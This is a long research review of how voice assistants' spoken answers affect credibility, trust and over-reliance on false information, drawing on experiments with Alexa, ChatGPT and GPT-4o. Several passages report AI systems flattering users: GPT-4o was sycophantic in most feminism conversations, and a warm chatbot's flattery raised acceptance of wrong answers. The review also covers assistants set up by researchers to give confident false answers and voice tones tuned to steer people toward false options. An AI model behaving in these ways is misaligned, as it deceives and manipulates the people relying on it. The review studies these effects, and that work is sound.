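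Most of the gap between listeners' and readers' ratings came from the false answers. Listeners rated false answers about 0.3 points higher than readers did in both experiments. They rated accurate answers only 0.12 and 0.11 points higher, differences that could easily be due to chance. False information lowered ratings by an estimated 0.57 points among readers and 0.36 among listeners in the first experiment, and by 0.50 and 0.31 in the second.

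Neither readers nor listeners were good at spotting errors. In the first experiment, readers rated the false answers 5.16 on average and listeners rated them 5.48, both well above the middle of the scale. Much of the listeners' misplaced belief would therefore have occurred with written answers too.

In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, false information lowered ratings more among people with little interest in the topic than among people who cared about it, the opposite of what they had expected. The more interested people may have skimmed answers they thought they already knew.

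### When nobody names a source

Answers in these experiments named a reputable source (such as an official authority), a weak one (such as a lifestyle magazine), or none. The table compares the average ratings of answers that named a reputable source with those of answers that named none.

| Group | Reputable source | No source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, first experiment | 5.65 | 5.37 | −0.28 |
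| Listeners, first experiment | 5.80 | 5.79 | −0.01 |
| Readers, second experiment | 5.60 | 5.58 | −0.02 |
| Listeners, second experiment | 5.81 | 5.91 | +0.10 |

In both experiments, listeners rated an answer with no source about as highly as one from a reputable source. They did pay attention to sources they heard, since naming a weak one cut their average rating to 5.40 in the first experiment. An assistant that reads from a poor page would therefore seem more credible if it left out the page's name. In the 2019 news audit, most answers to questions that Alexa understood had no identifiable source.

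It is less clear that this indifference is specific to speech. Showing that would require an interaction, meaning that leaving out the source affects readers and listeners differently. The first experiment found a clear interaction, but the second did not (*p* = 0.17, where *p* is the chance of a result at least this strong if no real difference exists), because this time readers hardly minded a missing source either. One table in the paper lists a significant result for a narrower comparison in the second experiment (*p* = 0.006), and the text does not explain the mismatch. The pattern among listeners appeared in both experiments, but it remains unclear whether readers are any more careful.

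People react more strongly to missing information when an assistant says aloud that it is missing. In one of three experiments in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024), 905 people imagined choosing a restaurant. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp, while others heard a recorded conversation with Google Assistant or read it as a chat. When the restaurant's hygiene grade was missing, the page marked it "Not Reported by Owner", and the Assistant said the owner had decided not to report it. People who heard or read the conversation were less willing to eat there than those who saw the page, and more likely to remember that the grade was missing. The recording had a stronger effect than the chat.

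The researchers then made the comparison stricter by using exactly the same sentence on the screen and in the recording. In this experiment, 801 people considered hiring a dog walker. About half received a customer's comment on him, and the rest learned that he had not enabled customer references. Among those who got no reference, listeners were again less inclined than readers to hire him, and they remembered the missing reference better.

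Differences between the two situations may explain why these results look like the opposite of Yoursearch's. Google Assistant told listeners that information was missing, whereas Yoursearch gave only the answer, and listeners can't hold an omission against an assistant if they don't notice it. A restaurant owner also has an obvious motive for hiding a hygiene grade, while an assistant has no obvious motive for leaving out a source. The choices were hypothetical and the data are from 2019, but the experiments suggest that listeners can become suspicious if something prompts them, which is relevant to whether spoken attribution would help.

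A screen may weaken such a prompt. In an earlier experiment by Gurney and colleagues that used recorded phone calls to a restaurant, people were less wary of the missing grade when they could also see the Yelp page.

### Is it the sound or the conversation?

Unlike a search snippet, an answer from Alexa is spoken and comes as a reply in a conversation. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences by adding a chatbot, which converses in text.

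Across two experiments, 1,222 people received short answers in one of three forms: a static encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing, or a voice assistant speaking. The first experiment used the names and looks of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa. In the second, some people got unbranded versions, which made no measurable difference.

Each person received some accurate answers and some flawed ones. Some of the errors were contradictions that a person could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

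| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice more credible than encyclopedia | Yes | Yes |
| Voice more credible than chatbot | Yes | No |
| Listeners worse than encyclopedia readers at telling accurate answers from flawed ones | Yes | Yes |
| Listeners worse at this than chatbot readers | Yes | No |
| Chatbot readers worse at this than encyclopedia readers | No | Yes |

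Only the differences between the voice and the encyclopedia appeared in both experiments. They confirm the main result from Yoursearch, but we can't tell from them whether sound or conversation was responsible, because the voice answers were both spoken and conversational.

Comparisons with the chatbot can separate the effect of listening from that of conversation. People read both the chatbot and the encyclopedia, so sound can't explain any difference between those two. In the second experiment, chatbot readers were worse than encyclopedia readers at telling accurate answers from flawed ones. In the first, listeners were worse at this than chatbot readers, although both received a conversational reply. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation each make errors harder to catch, which would make a chatbot's errors harder to catch than an encyclopedia's but easier than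 those in a spoken reply.

That is a reasonable reading of the two experiments together, but each half of it depends on a difference that appeared only once. The chatbot result may also have had more to do with pace than conversation, because the video revealed its text gradually while the encyclopedia page appeared all at once. To counter this, the researchers cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's answers seemed no more credible than Wikipedia's when its conversational style was less noticeable.

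When asked how trustworthy various sources are in general, participants rated online encyclopedias above both kinds of assistant. Yet they found individual answers more credible when an assistant gave them. A survey that asks people whether they trust Alexa could therefore miss this effect.

### What the proposed explanations predict

Gaiser and Utz based their experiments on a 2008 theory by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. It holds that features of a medium trigger mental shortcuts, or heuristics. One of these, the realism heuristic, leads people to trust a medium more when it resembles the real world. Speech resembles everyday life more than text does, so it should seem more credible. Listeners' ratings fit this prediction, but neither experiment measured whether anyone used the shortcut.

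Utz has also described two other possibilities. In conversation, people usually assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. Spoken language is also harder to process, and listeners may miss inconsistencies because they can't go back over it.

Anderl and colleagues tested versions of these ideas by asking participants about their experience afterwards. They asked about social presence (the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being), how easily people followed the answers, how much mental effort they made, and how much they enjoyed it. They then used a mediation analysis, which divides a difference in credibility into parts:

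$$c=c'+\sum_i a_i b_i$$

Here *c* is the total difference in credibility between two versions. For each reaction *i*, such as social presence, *a* is how much the version changed that reaction, and *b* is how strongly the reaction was associated with credibility. The measured reactions don't explain the remaining difference, *c′*.

As predicted, people in the first experiment felt more social presence with the voice (an average of 3.41 out of 7) and the chatbot (3.72) than with the encyclopedia (2.49). People who felt more of it also gave higher credibility ratings, so social presence might explain why a conversation is more convincing than an encyclopedia. But it doesn't explain why a spoken answer would be more convincing than a written one, because the chatbot scored at least as high as the voice.

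The other reactions lowered the voice's ratings. People found speech harder to follow than text, and they gave lower ratings to answers that were harder to follow. The researchers had expected people to enjoy the assistants more than the encyclopedia, but people enjoyed the voice least in both experiments. In the comparison with the encyclopedia, the positive and negative effects of these reactions largely cancelled out, so together they explained little of the difference in ratings.

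Listeners reported about as much mental effort as readers did. On a scale from 0 to 100, listeners in the first experiment averaged 86.9, chatbot readers 85.1 and encyclopedia readers 85.9. In the second, the averages were 77.5, 75.2 and 72.8. The differences were not significant in either experiment. This counts against the idea that listeners believe more because they simply stop trying. It doesn't show that they examined the answers as closely as readers did, because someone can work hard to keep up with a voice and still not notice that its second sentence contradicts its first.

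This evidence is all correlational, because the researchers measured these reactions but did not vary them one at a time. Someone who already believes an answer may be more likely to say that it seemed to come from an intelligent being.

Speech may also influence belief through listeners' feelings about the subject. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language modality influences risk perception*, gave 984 people the advantages and disadvantages of various technologies, either in writing or in recordings of a human speaker. In the first of three experiments, listeners rated the benefits of new technologies 2.37 points above the risks on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.62 points for readers. The later experiments showed the same pattern, and listeners' more positive feelings explained part of it. Speech made no such difference for familiar technologies such as nuclear energy.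 If the result carries over to assistants, a voice would matter most on subjects where listeners have no opinion yet, and people often ask about such subjects.

### Following advice that disappears

Spoken words vanish as soon as the listener has heard them, and this transience is the only explanation that researchers have tested by changing it directly. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), a Stanford project, tested it and measured choices instead of ratings. In five experiments with 6,103 adults, people followed recommendations more often when they heard them than when they read them. This held for human and automated voices, and for imaginary and real choices.

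*Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023) reports an experiment in which people followed a written recommendation as often as a spoken one when the text appeared word by word and each word soon disappeared. The researchers think that disappearing information creates a sense of urgency, which makes people want to decide at once.

An early version of the project casts doubt on social presence as the explanation. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019), 724 people chose among products after hearing or reading a recommendation. They followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones, even though they found the source of the spoken ones less human.

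Shoppers may also follow spoken advice because the alternatives are hard to keep in mind. In fifteen voice-shopping experiments reported in *Not-so Easy Listening*, people had more trouble comparing options they heard than options they read. When listening, they chose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often.

It is unclear how far these results apply to false answers. The Stanford recommendations were for things like brownies, blenders and beer, where no choice is wrong, so following one shows reliance but not over-reliance. The messages were short, people chose straight away, and Reese describes the effect as small. But the urgency the researchers describe would be dangerous for someone who had been given bad advice about treating a bleeding child.

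Transience can't be the whole explanation, because speech can raise ratings even when the text stays visible. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 American adults put 20 preset questions to a simulated language model. Everyone saw the answers as text, and about half also heard a synthetic voice read them out. People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate than people who only read them. The effect was stronger for general health questions and weaker for questions about medicines and careers.

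The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were right, so their study can't show whether the voice makes people accept more errors.

### Experiments that favour text

Findings on news are less consistent. Gaiser and Utz describe experiments from 2000 and 2001 in which people judged online news more favourably as text than as audio or video. In a 2021 study of WhatsApp messages, people found video more credible than text, but audio and text did not differ. In other studies, people considered television news more credible than newspapers, although television adds pictures as well as sound.

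Text has also done better in some experiments on persuasion. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), 450 people used an assistant that communicated by text or by voice. The text assistant seemed more human, contrary to what the researchers expected, and this improved people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. The voice took more mental effort, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, an experiment with 180 people, also found that on-screen recommendations were the most persuasive.

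These results may differ because an advertisement gives listeners a reason to be suspicious, which a factual lookup usually doesn't. The harsh reactions to the missing hygiene grade fit that idea. But the Stanford experiments also used product recommendations and found an advantage for speech, so a sales message alone can't explain the disagreement. Differences among voices may matter too. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) found that a voice was more persuasive than text when its intonation suited what the listener already knew.

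Hearing a speech can even make people better at judging whether it is fake. In one experiment from *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 501 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript and 81% from audio. The voice gave them clues, such as whether it sounded like the politician. An assistant's synthetic voice offers no equivalent clue, since it can read true and false sentences in the same tone.

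### Would the effect hold with today's assistants?

In the experiments with Yoursearch and with the three versions of ChatGPT, Wikipedia and Alexa, participants listened to recordings or watched somebody else's exchange rather than asking their own questions. Anderl and colleagues argue that real interaction would strengthen the effect of conversation. Gaiser and Utz add that people at home often do something else while they listen, so they may examine an answer even less. Both arguments are plausible, but these experiments did not test them.

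The voices are also out of date. Alexa's older speech is flatter and less responsive than that of GPT‑Live or Gemini 4 Live, which can hold a nearly normal conversation. Newer voices should increase the effect if social presence drives it, but would change little if the cause is transience, because their words disappear just as fast.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Utz worked on both sets of experiments that compared accurate with false answers, and the two sets shared several questions, including the ones about wolves and bones. The most recent work is Gaiser's doctoral thesis, defended in March 2026. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from the research institute where she wrote it, the thesis reports that people find identical information more credible when they hear it, even with no source, and that they rarely question a smart speaker's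 answers. The thesis continues the same line of research and is not an independent replication. No other group seems to have repeated the experiments with the voice assistants of 2025 and 2026.

Most of these studies measured what people said about an answer, so a shift of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale doesn't show how many more people would follow bad advice, such as feeding a wolf or tipping their head back. The little evidence on whether people check answers shows no effect of speech. In the study by Cohn and colleagues, people who heard the voice were as likely as the others to say they would verify an answer. In the first experiment by Anderl and colleagues, 44 of the 600 people recruited looked up facts online while taking part, and the share did not differ significantly among listeners, chatbot readers and encyclopedia readers. All of them were sitting at a device with a browser,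 but people who ask a kitchen speaker often aren't.

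## Does a more human-sounding voice raise trust further?

Listeners in the Yoursearch experiments rated false answers higher than readers did, even with Alexa's older, flatter voice. A more lifelike voice might widen that difference. OpenAI noted in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o that language models' factual errors can mislead users and may cause misplaced trust. It warned that a "human-like, high-fidelity voice" may make this worse, "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust".

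OpenAI cited two earlier publications for the warning but did not test it. Most of the card's safety tests could not have detected such an effect, because OpenAI turned written test questions into speech, played them to the model and scored only the text of its replies. These tests can show whether the model refuses a harmful spoken request, but not how listeners react to its voice. Some outside testers worried that false information would be more persuasive when spoken, especially if someone told the model to sound emotional.

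One test in the card did involve listeners, more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race easily. They heard a political audio clip from either GPT-4o or a human, or held a spoken conversation with one of them. GPT-4o's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as the human ones. A week later, GPT-4o's effect on opinions was close to zero.

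That is mildly reassuring about propaganda, but it doesn't show how voice affects trust in false answers. The test measured party preferences, not beliefs about facts, and the human and AI speakers could differ in what they said as well as how they sounded. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, but it used different methods for the two, so the ratings don't show that text persuades people more.

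Testing the warning properly would mean playing accurate and false answers in voices that differ in how human they sound. For each voice, a researcher could then calculate

$$G=\bar R_{\text{accurate}}-\bar R_{\text{false}}$$

where the two *R*s are people's average ratings of accurate and false answers. If a lifelike voice raised both ratings by half a point, *G* would stay the same. People would find false answers more believable, but they would tell them from accurate ones as well as before. If the voice raised only the ratings of false answers, *G* would shrink, as it did in the Yoursearch experiments when people listened instead of reading.

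### Why a lifelike voice might mislead

One explanation is that people start to treat a talking system as an independent agent. Anuschka Schmitt, an information systems researcher at the London School of Economics, led a paper on this tendency, which researchers call agency attribution. LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) summarises her argument that people apply old habits to new things that resemble familiar ones. Someone used to judging people by their voices may judge a machine the same way, even while knowing it is a machine. Schmitt says a natural voice can therefore make a system seem more capable and reliable than it is.

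Her team reached this view by reviewing earlier research and existing products. The summary reports no new experiment, so it offers no estimate of how much a better voice adds to trust. The argument also has a gap, because people can see something as an agent without believing it. Many people doubt a salesman, for example, precisely because they know he is an independent agent.

### Do people like realistic voices more?

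The clearest evidence is that people prefer voices that sound more human. In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) had 50 people in the United States rate three synthetic male voices. One was a standard Amazon voice, made with an older method that joins pieces of recorded speech. Neural networks generated the other two, which sounded more natural. People found both neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals than the standard voice.

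Differences in speed and pitch may also explain the result. The older voice spoke about 100 words a minute, compared with 150 and 180 for the neural voices, and its pitch varied less. People might have preferred a faster, livelier voice even if it sounded no more human.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) made videos of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot, and it had one of four voices: the basic synthetic voice on Apple computers, a newer AI-generated voice, a real man's voice, or the same man's voice edited to sound robotic. The researchers analysed answers from 785 people, who each watched one three-minute video.

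Thirty-two of the 195 people who heard the edited voice called it unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. People found the AI-generated and real voices more human-like than the basic one and liked them more. They liked the AI-generated voice about as much as the real one. Otto's voice had more effect than its body on how human it seemed, and people rated the loudspeaker as slightly more human-like than the robot.

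### Does liking turn into trust?

Haresamudram and colleagues measured trust with two questionnaires, one about qualities people look for in other people, such as competence and integrity, and one about qualities they look for in technology, such as reliability and helpfulness. Scores on both questionnaires showed no statistically significant difference among the three voices. This was a demanding test of whether realism builds trust, because one of the voices was a real person's.

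The result is less certain for the technology questionnaire. Its *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while the other questionnaire's was 0.296. When the researchers included the edited voice, the technology result became significant (*p* = 0.039), but no two voices differed significantly in follow-up comparisons.

Trust also had little room to rise. Otto completed its task successfully in every video, and the median trust score was 6 out of 7 in five of the six main groups and 5 in the group that saw the loudspeaker with the basic voice. Watching the assistant succeed may have affected trust so much that the voice could add little. The experiment is therefore better evidence about trust in an assistant that works than about trust in one that has just made a mistake.

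A smaller experiment did find a difference in rated trust. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues had 81 people listen to medical advice in German in two synthetic female voices. The human-like voice was expressive, with audible breaths and an occasional "ähm". The researchers slowed the machine-like voice slightly and lowered its pitch to make it sound flat. People rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

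Röthlingshöfer and colleagues played people samples of both voices and asked them to rate the voices themselves, whereas Haresamudram and colleagues asked about the assistant, and each person encountered only one version. Hearing both voices makes the contrast obvious, so it may produce differences in ratings that would not appear when someone uses a single assistant at home.

Other findings are mixed. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a review of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, which found that human-like features moderately increased trust in robots. But those features can include faces, bodies and gestures as well as voices. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues with animated characters, in which people found an older synthetic voice more trustworthy than a neural one. A realistic voice may therefore raise rated trust in some settings, but its effect on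 trust is much less consistent than its effect on liking.

### Does a realistic voice change what people decide?

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also measured decisions. Each person read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a reason in two or three sentences. It agreed with the person's choice in half of the cases and disagreed in the rest. The person then chose again. The two voices used the same words for each recommendation, apart from the human-like voice's hesitations.

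| Measure | Voice agreed | Voice disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the person changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence, in points | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

How human the voice sounded made no measurable difference to any of the three results, although what it said mattered a great deal. The researchers' statistical model implies that, when the recommendation disagreed, a typical participant would switch about 45% of the time with the human-like voice and 42% with the machine-like one. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

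The evidence that a more human-sounding voice had no effect is stronger for confidence than for choices. Agreement from the voice raised people's confidence by about one point relative to disagreement. This effect differed by only 0.05 points between the two voices, with a margin of error from −0.33 to 0.24, so a large difference is unlikely. For changes of diagnosis, the margin was very wide, partly because people almost never switched when the voice agreed with them, so the study could have missed a modest effect on choices.

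Both voices also sounded fairly artificial to the participants, so a voice as natural as those of current assistants might have more influence. The sample skewed young, with 85% under 35. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong, so the experiment measured reliance but not over-reliance. It does show that people readily defer to spoken advice, since they changed their minds in roughly four cases out of ten even with the flat voice.

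Meal choices gave a different result. In a second stage of their study, Dubiel and colleagues asked 101 people to choose the more appealing of two meals, four times over. For 73 of them, the older voice described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described the other. These people chose the meals described by the neural voice more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured the strength of the preference with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

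$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{10.5}{146}}\approx 0.27$$

Here *χ²* measures how far the choices departed from an even split between the voices, and *n* is the number of observations. They describe 0.27 as a small to medium effect. But 146 is exactly twice 73, so they appear to have counted each person twice, once for choices in favour of the neural voice and once for choices against it, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

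People seemed to underestimate the voice's influence. They rated seven factors that might have affected their choices, such as the ingredients and past experience with similar dishes, and the way the voice presented the meal ranked lowest on average. But its rank did not differ significantly from those of three other factors, so this is only weak evidence that people were unaware of the effect.

A choice between two meals is a matter of taste and has no correct answer. People also compared the two voices directly, which they seldom do when an assistant answers a question. The medical experiment found no effect, and it is closer to a real lookup because one voice gave one recommendation at a time.

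### When a conversation only feels persuasive

A long conversation gives a voice more time to influence a listener than a single answer does. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such conversations on 616 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. They rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far).

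The researchers told GPT-4o to maintain one of these two positions or gave it none, and did not tell it to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, people who heard the "not far enough" side moved 0.96 points towards it, and those who heard the "too far" side moved 0.38 points towards that. Even without an assigned position, GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The control group had no conversation and only recorded a short statement of their own views, while everyone else heard GPT-4o speak through the same speech software. The results show that a spoken conversation can change opinions, but they don't separate the voice's effect from that of the arguments. A typed conversation with the same arguments might have worked just as well. The researchers describe evidence comparing voice and text agents as sparse.

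Frantzi and colleagues also examined sycophancy, defined as supporting the user's view without any real challenge to it. An AI model classified the transcripts and agreed with a human coder on about 92% of judgements in a test sample. It labelled 87% to 98% of conversations as sycophantic, depending on the position GPT-4o had to maintain. People in sycophantic conversations felt that GPT-4o was more in line with their views, enjoyed the exchange more and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy was not associated with how much participants' opinions changed.

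How persuaded people feel can therefore differ from how much their opinions change, which is a reason not to treat ratings of an assistant as a measure of its influence. The finding about opinion change is fairly weak, however, because so few conversations lacked sycophancy. The estimated effect was −0.05 points (standard error 0.25), with a 95% range of about −0.54 to 0.44. That range includes effects as large as the 0.38-point opinion shift in the "too far" conversations.

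### Accent, tone and false answers

The experiments on realism did not test whether people accept more false answers from a lifelike voice. Studies that included false information varied other features, such as accent and tone.

A prestigious accent may make errors harder to notice. In an online experiment based on Yoursearch, 199 American students heard answers from a fictional smart speaker app called SearchBot. All the voices were neural, half with American accents and half with British. Half the answers contained false information, such as the claim that smoking a hookah is much less risky than smoking cigarettes.

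Students rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 100. The gap *G* between accurate and false answers was 12.0 points for American accents and 8.1 for British ones, so students could tell the answers apart with either accent, but less well with the British one. This matches the pattern in OpenAI's warning, although the cause was accent, not realism. The difference between accents appeared only in the accuracy ratings, not in ratings of how believable or authentic the same answers were, so the result needs replicating.

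Experience may weaken the effect of accent. Students who rarely or never used voice assistants rated answers in a British accent 3.7 points more accurate than those in an American accent. Students who used assistants at least once a month showed no such difference, but they rated the voices as more trustworthy in general.

An authoritative tone had a far larger effect in a study of Mandarin speech. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 36 young Chinese adults shopping and factual question-answering tasks, using synthetic female voices that sounded neutral, authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. In one question-answering task, participants chose among several pieces of information while the researchers tried to steer them to a false one. Participants chose the false one 22.7% of the time with the neutral voice and 77.3%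 with the authoritative voice, which was firm, steady and low.

This is the most direct evidence that a voice can lead people to accept something false, and it comes from choices instead of ratings. It is hard to take at face value, though, because the sample was small and the researchers recruited it by asking participants to invite people they knew. The false option may also have stood out if it was the only one with the authoritative voice, a contrast that is absent when a smart speaker gives one answer in one voice.

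Friendly and emotional voices were often most effective at moderate strength, and an exaggerated urgent voice could make people resist. In an earlier check, 24 listeners identified the style of a voice 72.2% of the time, but they could tell the normal version from the exaggerated one only 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could therefore make a voice somewhat more forceful without most listeners noticing.

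A realistic voice could make such effects easier to produce, since a flat, mechanical voice can't sound warm or commanding. But the harm would then come from the tone a company chose, and a realistic voice could also sound uncertain when an answer is doubtful.

### An assistant with a personality like the user's

*Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), describes an experiment led by researchers at NJIT and Penn State University. The results suggest that people who like an assistant's voice may be less inclined to accept whatever it says, so the most likeable assistants may not be the most dangerous.

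The 401 participants first completed a survey that measured how extroverted they were. They then heard an assistant whose voice the researchers had made introverted or extroverted by changing its pitch, speed and volume. Some participants chose their assistant from five voices. Others received a random voice that they believed the researchers had matched to their personality, and a control group received a random voice without being told it was matched. The assistant then gave false information about COVID-19 in reply to questions such as who should not get the vaccine.

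People enjoyed the assistant more when its personality resembled their own, yet they seemed to resist its false answers better. Of the 108 participants who had not been vaccinated, 41 said afterwards that they would get the vaccine, and 25 of those 41 had heard a voice with a similar personality. NJIT reports that half of the unvaccinated people with a matching voice changed their minds. That implies a group of about 50, which leaves 16 out of 58, or 28%, among the rest. The margin of error for the difference is

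$$0.50-0.28\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{50}+\frac{0.28\times0.72}{58}}\approx0.22\pm0.18$$

The true difference could therefore be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 40. A stated intention to get vaccinated is also indirect evidence that someone rejected a false answer, because people may change their minds about a vaccine for other reasons.

S. Shyam Sundar, whose theory of mental shortcuts inspired the Yoursearch experiments, co-wrote the study. He had expected a voice like the listener's own to make misinformation more convincing. He suggests that people listen more carefully to such a voice, which helps them notice when a message is trying to persuade them. He says other researchers should repeat the study before anyone designs an assistant around it.

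## When do people act on a wrong answer instead of checking it?

Most of the studies of voices measured ratings, which don't show what people do with a wrong answer. To find that out, researchers can measure the over-reliance rate:

$$\text{over-reliance rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that people accept}}{\text{wrong answers that people receive}}$$

If someone receives ten wrong answers and accepts six, their rate is 60%.

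How often people agree with an assistant overall is a poor measure of over-reliance, because most answers are right and people can reasonably accept those. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 paper by Shaw and Nave, measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. In the first experiment, 238 people worked on seven reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot if they wished. The researchers had secretly set it to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to the others. People consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

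Suppose the users of an assistant that is right 95% of the time behave the same way. They would agree with it on

$$0.95\times92.7\%+0.05\times79.8\%\approx92.1\%$$

of questions. People who accepted just as many right answers but rejected every wrong one would agree with it 88.1% of the time. The over-reliance rates of the two groups are 80% and zero, yet their overall agreement differs by only four points.

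The figure of 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, which the chatbot gave whenever it was wrong. Another 121 people who worked without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so some of those who followed its bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. Still, accuracy fell to 31.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. People with access to it were also more confident in their answers overall (77.0% compared with 65.3%).

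### Who checks an answer?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether easy access to other sources prevents over-reliance. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's written answer. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. A button opened a Google search, and people could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

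Most people either always checked or never did. For all six questions, 82 people opened web pages other than chatbots and AI summaries, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether they checked, so nothing in the wrong answers seemed to prompt people to look further.

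Opening ordinary web pages did not measurably improve accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict or mislead. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, the chatbot wrongly answered the malaria mosquito instead of a tigress from Champawat in India. A quick search finds many pages about deadly mosquitoes, so it could easily seem to confirm the mistake. Checking would probably help more with questions on which good sources agree, such as how to stop a nosebleed.

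The chatbot's answers came with working links, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened. People who checked the answers nearly always ran their own search. If people treat a voice assistant's on-screen links the same way, the links will do little to help them check answers, even when they are looking at the screen.

Some people received a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Warmth did not measurably change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. For example, if half of people accepted a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about two-thirds would accept it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (0.66, compared with 0.72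 for wrong answers on the same scale), so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

### When checking takes time

Checking is harder when the evidence is in a recording that people can't skim. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about news and history whose answers were in short videos (under a minute) or longer ones (one to five minutes). Some people had only the videos, and others could also type questions to an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third.

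In that third round, people answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without watching the part that contained the answer. When they skipped that part, their accuracy fell to about 20%. People who watched it scored only 5 to 9 points lower than those who had no assistant.

Few people checked what the assistant told them. With the helpful assistant, people asked it and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of questions about short videos and 9.9% of those about longer ones. With the deceptive assistant, these shares rose to 15.7% and 13.8%, so a few people seem to have become suspicious. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 throughout, which means that people who had accepted a false answer saw little need to check it.

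An accuracy of 20% does not mean an over-reliance rate of 80%, because some people never asked the assistant and a small share of its supposedly false answers were correct. Skipping the video was also a sensible way to save time in the rounds when the assistant was helpful, since people who skipped the relevant part scored only 5 to 8 points lower than those who watched it.

### Suspecting, checking and finding the error

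A person can accept a wrong answer because they never doubt it, doubt it but don't check, or check and miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies with these steps in mind. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism, so most can't show at which step people failed.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisors that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. People might check these advisors' answers less because they assume the organisation has vetted them. The review found few direct studies of such advisors in real use, so nobody yet knows whether a familiar brand has this effect. The same uncertainty applies to Alexa and Siri.

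People can also fail to benefit from a system that can give the right answer. The review describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the models identified them in fewer than 34.5%. That was no better than people using their ordinary resources, and making users more suspicious of every answer would not have solved the problem.

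### Does experience teach people when to doubt?

Over-reliance would shrink with use if people learned from an assistant's mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four text-chat experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor that argued for an answer assigned by the researchers, and they could change their own answer after each discussion.

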